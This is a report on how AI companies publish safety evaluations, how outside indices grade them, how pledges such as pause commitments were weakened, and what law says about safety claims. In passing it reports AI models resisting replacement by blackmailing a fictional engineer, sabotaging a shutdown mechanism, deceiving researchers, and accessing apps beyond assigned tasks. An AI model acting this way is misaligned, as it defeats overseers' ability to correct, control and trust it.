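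In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) use four cases like these to argue that companies should report both kinds of evaluation. People can get around safeguards by wording requests cleverly, retraining the model or stealing its weights. The developer of a model like A could therefore offer it through its own servers but should guard the weights closely and never publish them. C is safe for now, but its developer needs working safeguards before building anything more capable.

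Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that OpenAI's system card for o1 gave detailed results for dangerous capabilities both before and after safeguards were applied. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results after safeguards. Anthropic reported only results before safeguards, using a "low-refusal" version of Claude, and didn't say how often that version still refused. Meta's public account of Llama 3.1's chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence saying that it had found no meaningful help for malicious users.

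Bowen and colleagues also tried the method on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. They then measured how often the models complied with 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. With 39 requests, one answer changes the compliance rate by more than two percentage points, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a judgment of the models.

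One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals now shows whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model. Another objection is that a version without safeguards would be more dangerous if stolen. They think strict access rules can manage that risk. They acknowledge that their approach mainly addresses misuse by people and gives little information about a model that deceives its developers.

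### Do the results support the conclusions?

A report can include everything on a checklist and still reach a poorly supported conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring website AI Lab Watch, complained that companies often published high scores and then declared the model safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

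OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below its danger threshold. Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4, but for one key set of three tests it reported only that the model did generally better than its predecessor, which had already passed two of them.

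Stein-Perlman also thought companies were getting too little out of their models in tests:

- METR, an independent evaluator, had got a score of 0.51 from an older Claude model on a set of AI research tasks where Anthropic got 0.21.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

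Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also don't prove that the companies released dangerous models. He thinks Meta's model was harmless, but that Meta's tests didn't give the company good reason to say so.

Later reports have improved in some ways, and companies rely less on the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as potentially dangerous in biology without definite proof that it was, and applied stricter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it said the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models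 were available by the time such studies ended.

The same month, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a separate report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's risk reports are much closer to the explained reasoning that Stein-Perlman wanted, although in October METR found one report's argument about misalignment far from adequate.

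OpenAI set another good example in November 2026, when it released a tool for identifying images of child sexual abuse and published details of how well it worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had previously relied on a few such tools whose makers revealed very little about the tools' performance.

Comparing models is still hard because, as Campsie and colleagues found in September 2026, companies often run different tests, or use different versions, tools and settings for the same test. A deeper problem is that a company can report its tests completely and honestly and still be wrong about the model, as Anthropic showed the same month when it admitted that its pre-release checks had missed severe misalignment. Companies have become franker about uncertainty in their reports, but outsiders can't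 check the conclusions much more easily than before.

### Four attempts to score the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these measurements. In its July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Staff collected evidence until June 3, so the grades don't reflect the summer's hacking incidents or Astra. The grades for the best-known American developers were:

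| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |

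The institute both grades AI companies and campaigns on AI. In 2023 it organized an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and it says one aim of the index is to put reputational pressure on them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the graders also have serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute doesn't publish individual graders' marks, and each grader could decide how much each indicator counted. Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. Neither Mistral nor xAI had answered the survey.

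These leanings probably lower every company's grade, especially for existential safety, and favor companies that talk a lot about catastrophe. They are less likely to explain the whole ranking, because researchers with a different aim got nearly the same order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about data, computing power, testing and use. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Klyman took a job at Google after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

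The average score on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers had changed the criteria and added several secretive companies. Some of the decline was real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters because a model may do well on a test simply because it has seen the questions.

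IBM came first with 95, but the score measures transparency rather than safety. A company could score high by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardized test reports, warns that developers could use high scores for complete documentation for safety-washing, since such scores don't measure how rigorous the tests were.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' promises rather than their reports. It checked twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying one another.

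Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and seven didn't mention internal audit. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk management group SaferAI, based the criteria largely on a scheme that their own colleagues had proposed. They scored only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

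The oldest of the four studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the eight commitments that AI companies made from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, but the companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and some had good reason not to. A zero meant that the study had not found enough evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise.

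### Late and missing reports

Several companies have released models before reporting on their safety. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, though it called the release experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and, in June, the fuller report that Reed and colleagues studied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card about six weeks later. It also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework by more than three months. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

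By September 2026, all five American developers were publishing some kind of report. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online guide, covers recent models from each of them and puts the documentation for OpenAI's Astra at 28,000 words. A long report can still omit something the company promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The complaint also raises a legal question, but even if OpenAI broke no law, the omission would leave readers without an assessment of one of the most serious dangers.

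Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had published model-specific safety results, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such results, so it is a poor guide to how China compares with the United States now.

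### Promises that changed

A late report clearly breaks a promise, but companies have also rewritten their promises. The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI explains that the old policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Anthropic dropped the requirement on February 24, 2026.

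Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a crossing would not persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models' weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services, which the research organization RAND considered impossible at the time. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

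The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced the regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that was appropriate, and in November it voluntarily delayed training its next model.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. An Anthropic employee replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy always allowed for changes, explicitly including changes to key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

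Anthropic followed its procedure for revising the policy and gave its reasons publicly. But customers, recruits and officials had heard since 2023 that the company would stop if it couldn't make a model safe, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest. If a company can withdraw a promise when it is likely to become hard to keep, outsiders can't infer much from it about what the company will do under pressure.

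On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that its stricter security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days after the amendment, it released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that such clauses can lower standards across the whole industry. If each company may match a less careful competitor, then once one company cuts back, all the others may follow.

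Without a record of changes, outsiders may not notice that a company has weakened its safety policy. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and marks the changes in most new ones. In 2024 it also reported several of its own lapses, including tests it had finished three days late. This openness makes its weakened commitments easier to find than those of a company that replaces a web page without notice. A simple count of broken promises could therefore penalize the company that keeps the best records.

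### Findings that stay inside

System cards cover particular models, but companies also do general safety research, and they don't publish all of it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made Gemini look bad.

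The most common reasons for not publishing are probably that writing a paper takes weeks researchers could spend on something else, and that many results seem too small to be worth the effort. But companies can also have commercial reasons. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that some self-driving car companies kept crash data to themselves because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI company that discovered a cheap way to stop models from deceiving users could also be tempted to keep it secret, although everyone would be safer if its rivals used it too.

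Bad publicity also discourages openness. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its Claude 4 system card that Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test. Many headlines treated this as a scandal about Claude, though Anthropic soon found similar behavior in other companies' models. A competitor that had seen the same behavior and not reported it would have avoided the bad press.

Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains exactly how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others do the same. Publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it invites attacks, and publishing all the questions in a test can ruin it, because they may end up in the training data of future models. Anthropic lists public safety, privacy, legal compliance and intellectual property among its grounds for cutting text from risk reports. Intellectual property is partly a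 commercial reason, and readers who see only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which reason applied.

Companies can often report a result without revealing the dangerous details. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question from a private test, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least say whether a model crossed a danger threshold, and give the full results to a government testing institute, which would publish a summary. Under STREAM's rules, a company can leave out sensitive details and still get credit if an outside party has seen those details and vouches for them.

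## How do mixed motives change what outsiders can conclude?

When a company leaves something out of a safety report, outsiders have to guess why. It is also hard for them to judge what the company does publish, because a company that profits from a statement might have made it whether or not it was true. Economists who have studied such statements find that outsiders can usually learn something from them, but less than it appears.

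### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. A careless company can say "We take safety extremely seriously" as easily as a careful one. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform people if speaker and listener want similar things, and that it generally conveys less as their interests diverge. An AI company and a bank both want a chatbot that never leaks the bank's records, so the bank can give some weight even to a vague assurance about that. A similar assurance about a danger that would mostly harm strangers deserves less weight, because the company has less of a stake in preventing it.

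A costly signal, such as Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares, is easier to believe. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to finish. The size of the cost matters less than how much it differs between sincere and insincere people. A long warranty, for example, costs a maker of reliable cars far less than it costs a maker of unreliable ones. A $10 million gift to a safety charity costs a careful AI company and a careless one the same, so either could make it as advertising.

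Specific claims can also damage a company's reputation if they turn out to be false. When a company publishes an exact test score and enough detail for others to repeat the test, outsiders have more reason to believe the score, because a false one could be exposed.

### When is silence bad news?

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out an argument that companies should end up disclosing almost everything voluntarily. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 then gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the company with 50 publishes too, and then the one with 30 does too. Buyers can work out that the last silent company has the worst score.

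The argument fails if buyers don't know whether a company has a score. A company that has never tested its model for deception has no result to hide, and one that fears the result can avoid running the test. The argument also fails if publishing does harm, since a careful company may withhold a good result that would help attackers. If companies can report only their most flattering tests, as some have, a published score doesn't distinguish good companies from bad ones. The argument also requires everyone to agree on which results are good, but a high score on a hacking test frightens some buyers of AI and attracts others.

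Even when these conditions roughly hold, people often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavorable. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings had carried labels voluntarily, and most of the fattier ones had not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after the change, which suggests that many shoppers had not understood what a missing label meant. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found something similar in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players withheld low numbers, and the guesses were consistently too high.

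An AI company's silence is probably most suspicious when it leaves out results it usually reports. If a company has reported biology tests for its last five models but not for its sixth, it almost certainly has the results or has deliberately stopped testing. Silence about a danger that hardly anyone tests for is a much weaker reason for suspicion.

### Two invented examples

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives how much a statement should change someone's confidence. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

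Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe. The company gives a good report to 90% of its safe models and, by mistake, to 20% of its unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 630 of those get a good report. The other 300 are unsafe and 60 of them get one too. Of the 690 models with good reports, 630 are safe, so a good report should raise the outsider's confidence to 91%:

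0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.91

If pressure to sell leads the company to give good reports to 70% of its unsafe models, there are 210 misleading reports instead of 60, and a good report raises confidence only to 75%. The company treats its safe models as before, but outsiders can no longer tell them apart from most of the unsafe ones.

In the second example, a company warns about a danger that an outsider had given a 30% chance of being real. If the danger were real, the company would give this warning 80% of the time. The warning's value as evidence depends on how often the company would also give it if the danger were not real, perhaps because alarm makes its products sound powerful.

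| Statement | Confidence before | Chance of the statement if it is true | Chance of the statement if it is false | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | 70% | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| "The model is safe" | 70% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| "The danger is real" | 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| "The danger is real" | 30% | 80% | 70% | 33% |

A company that says whatever suits it therefore loses the ability to reassure people or to warn them. If the danger in the last row is real, the company's conflict of interest has made a true warning almost useless.

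But even in that row, confidence goes up slightly. "They would say that anyway" is a good reason to return to roughly one's earlier belief, but not to believe the opposite. People make this mistake when they treat an AI company's warning as proof that the danger is fake.

An admission against a company's interest can be stronger evidence than the same admission from a neutral source. Suppose a company eager to reassure people gives good reports to 99% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. If it gives a model a bad report, an outsider's confidence that the model is safe should fall from 70% to about 7%. A bad report from the more careful company in the first example would lower it only to about 23%, because that company more often gives safe models bad reports.

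Mixed motives are hard to account for in AI because people disagree about where a company's interest lies. Readers who think AI companies profit from reassurance will find Anthropic's September account of its reckless models unusually credible, while those who think the companies profit from alarm may read it as another advertisement. Both groups could be applying Bayes' rule correctly, starting from different beliefs about what is profitable.

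### Sponsored research in medicine

Nobody has measured how often AI companies report favorably on unsafe models. The closest substitute is research on drugs and medical devices, where companies also pay for many tests of their own products.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared studies by who had paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favorable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true difference could be in either direction.

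The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias therefore probably comes from choices that these checks don't catch, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or not publishing a disappointing trial. Part of the gap may not be bias, because companies tend to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

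A small surplus of good news, such as the ratio of 1.27, is compatible with a large loss of information. In the first invented example, the careful company gives good reports to 69% of its models and the biased company to 84%, which is only 1.22 times as many, but the share of unsafe models that pass rises from 20% to 70%. The Cochrane figures don't show that medicine is this bad, since nobody knows how the extra favorable results divide between good and bad products.

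Medicine also has a way to find unpublished studies, which AI lacks. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, journals had left out 22, published 11 as if they were positive, and published only 3 with their unfavorable results intact. Turner's team could make this comparison because the agency had a list of the trials and its own analysis of each. No public body has a comparable list of the tests that AI companies run.

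As with drug trials, sponsors' results in AI tend to favor sponsors, even when the work looks competent and nobody has committed fraud. But the size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI. Drug trials have fairly standard measures of success, while AI companies are still inventing theirs, which leaves more room for favorable choices. However, outsiders can test many AI models as soon as they go on sale, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years. The direction of the bias is also less certain, because warning that a product might be catastrophically powerful could attract customers to an AI company but not to a drug company.

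### The penalty for candor

In May 2025, Anthropic learned how the public may react to an unflattering result. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test behind the best-known finding in the Claude Opus 4 system card. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the researchers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose him. They had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting replacement and manipulation.

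The headlines were alarming, and some people on social media said the results made users distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Another test, in which the model alerted the authorities to conduct it classified as unethical, also caused an outcry.

A month later Anthropic ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models from several developers. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals had the same problem, but it published the code so that they could check the results. Before those results came out, a customer who had read only the headlines might have left Anthropic for a company whose model behaved much the same way.

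The rivals may never have run such a test, rather than hidden the results. In that case, companies are penalized for looking for problems as well as for reporting them. Legal risk can be another reason to keep quiet. Anthropic has told investors that its public statements about risk could be used against it in court. Warnings about AI in general can also draw criticism. In the September essay, Amodei complained that informing the public about risks gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

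Goldman worried that the reaction to Opus 4 would lead other companies to disclose less. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the findings companies decided not to publish. All five large American developers were publishing some kind of safety report by September 2026, so the backlash at least didn't end the practice.

Once a model is on sale, a company that says nothing about a flaw risks having someone else describe it first. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page for its safety test results, and within days an outside group, Palisade Research, announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

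The penalty for admitting a flaw is also useful, because outsiders would have little reason to believe an admission that carried no penalty. But a heavy enough penalty will stop companies from admitting flaws at all. Customers and journalists could reduce it by comparing a company that reports bad behavior with what they know about its competitors, and by treating a test that a competitor never published as an unknown rather than a pass.

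### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the problem was safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) notes that The New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards.

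OpenAI gave up a product, GPT-6.1, that it expected to be much better than its predecessor, especially at working without human help, which is a large part of what businesses pay for. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so customers still had new products to buy. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so OpenAI probably lost about a month of the extra sales GPT-6.1 would have brought in. It had also paid to train GPT-6.1, but it would have spent that money whether or not it released the model, and it may have reused some of the work in the next version.

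A company that cared only about money might well have shelved the model too. A model that deceives its users and opens apps without permission is a defective product, and customers would have complained. OpenAI's models had already broken into real computer systems that summer. Another incident would have been badly timed, because the company was preparing to sell shares and AI companies were about to sign voluntary safety commitments with President Trump.

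For that reason, outsiders can infer little from the decision about what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that behaved perfectly for them but also gave terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon. Holding that model back would cost OpenAI a lot and bring few commercial benefits.

The decision is better evidence about OpenAI's tests. At least one model failed shortly before its planned launch and managers acted on the result, which counts against any suspicion that the company's models always pass regardless of how they test. In terms of the first invented example, this is a reason to lower the estimate of how often an unsafe model gets a good report, so OpenAI's later good reports are somewhat more informative. But this is only one case, and outsiders don't know how many models passed that should have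 failed.

### Anthropic's training delay

Two months later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

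The delay could cost Anthropic close to $800 million in revenue. That estimate assumes that the launch slips by the full six weeks, a period in which Anthropic takes in nearly $8 billion at its third-quarter rate, and that the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth. But the launch may slip by much less, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other stages of development while they wait. Anthropic could also use some of the idle computers to serve customers, which it may even have welcomed, since it had been spending heavily on short-term computing power.

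Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, rather than its effect on revenue. Lifland reports that the median in their model is only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. They think this is a slight underestimate, and they expect a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by that wait too, comparing it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

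The forecast doesn't show that the delay was insincere. Amodei said its main purpose was to make time for security and alignment work, and six weeks could be useful for that even if it barely slows the field. But the small effect makes the delay weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, because if the company falls only a few days behind on capabilities, it has probably given up little of its position in the race.

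Some of the company's other measures look more expensive. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Those people would otherwise have been improving its products. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, which could hold back products that are ready to sell.

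Anthropic had reasons besides safety to announce a delay. A company asking for rules is more persuasive if it already follows some of them, and Amodei presented these measures as showing that the company believed in the law he was proposing. Lotz also notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

Recruitment is another possible motive. In the same essay Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention such practices mainly to show that they would fit in. The views of existing staff may matter too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, asked the government to help develop ways of slowing AI and said competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. By the end of November,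 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed it.

The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced the delay is poor evidence that investors liked the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares added to their early gain and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. But they had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). A Chinese market report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), linked the new rise to rumors of strong November revenue. The company had finished selling its shares eleven days before the announcement, so a bad reaction could not have reduced what it raised.

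A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was safety-washing, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and reached a natural gap before the next. Another reader replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. That is reasonable, given that Anthropic employees have criticized the company publicly, but they are more likely to expose an outright lie than a gap that would have occurred anyway. An employee might not know when the next run would otherwise have started, or might see nothing wrong with describing a convenient pause as a cautious one.

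January will be a better test, because Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic starts on time without explaining what it improved, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it made real progress or the delay was a gap that would have occurred anyway. A long extension while competitors released better models would be much harder to explain as publicity.

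## What does the law require companies to say, and when is a safety claim unlawful?

American law lets AI companies keep quiet about much of their safety work, but it punishes some false statements to investors and customers. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to publish certain facts about their models' dangers. New York and the European Union have passed similar laws.

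### False statements to investors

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead because the speaker has left out something important. Section 11 applies only to the registration statement for a share sale, but Rule 10b-5 can apply to an interview, a social media post or a pitch to a private investor. In return, investors who sue under it have more to prove:

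- the company said something false or misleading about a material fact;
- the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, which lawyers call "scienter";
- the investors relied on the statement, which courts usually presume if the shares trade on a large public market;
- the investors lost money because of the deception, typically when the truth came out and the price fell.

A company can break the rule with a statement that wasn't meant for investors. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that advertisements for an epilepsy drug in medical journals could support a securities suit, because financial analysts might rely on the technical details. The investors eventually lost because they couldn't show that the company had known the advertisements were misleading. A system card is similar in that it is technical, written mainly for specialists, and useful to anyone trying to value the company.

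The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to speak. Under this ruling, a company that publishes nothing about whether its model deceives people is legally safer than one that publishes only its favorable results.

Courts also dismiss suits over puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on vague praise. In an early AI example, investors sued Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to judge borrowers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025), a federal court in Ohio held that calling Upstart's model a "fairly magical thing" was loose optimism that nobody could verify. But it let the investors sue over statements that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional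 credit scoring and could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy. Because the ruling came early in the case, the court considered only whether those statements were specific enough to be false, not whether they were actually false.

Investors could check Upstart's claim of a "significant advantage", even though the phrase is imprecise, because the company named the method it was comparing its model with. They could look at how well each predicted which borrowers would repay. By the same reasoning, "we take safety extremely seriously" is almost certainly puffery, while "our model refuses dangerous requests more often than our competitors' models" probably is not. The claim from earlier in this report, "the safest model for business," falls somewhere in between, and a court might ask whether the company had just published a table of test results.

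### "AI-washing"

The first American enforcement cases over statements about AI involved exaggerated claims of ability. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making claims about their use of AI that they could not substantiate. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor" (Weiner, 2026, *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*). The two firms settled for $400,000 in total.

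Later cases involved larger sums and cruder alleged lies. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes the prosecution of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, for allegedly trying to defraud investors of $40 million. Saniger had told them the app was fully automated. Prosecutors say its level of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate was a private company, so fraud law also applies to startups that have never sold shares to the public.

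The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began its own campaign against deceptive AI claims in September 2024. Two months later it brought a case about safety claims against Evolv, a maker of AI-powered security scanners. Evolv had told schools that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed knives and flagged laptops and binders. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. Schools could check Evolv's claim against the scanners' daily results, which is rarely possible with a claim about preventing a catastrophe.

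Private suits are increasing too, though from a small base. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Cooley, cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 129% from 2023. Weiner cites a different count of 51 over five years, most of which alleged that companies had overstated their AI abilities. These cases are a fair guide to how courts handle boasts about AI, but a much poorer guide to how they would handle a disputed claim that a model is under control.

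### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Consumer protection law is easier to use against a safety claim than securities law, because a state doesn't need to show that anyone bought shares or that the company meant to deceive. The leading case began on June 1, 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.

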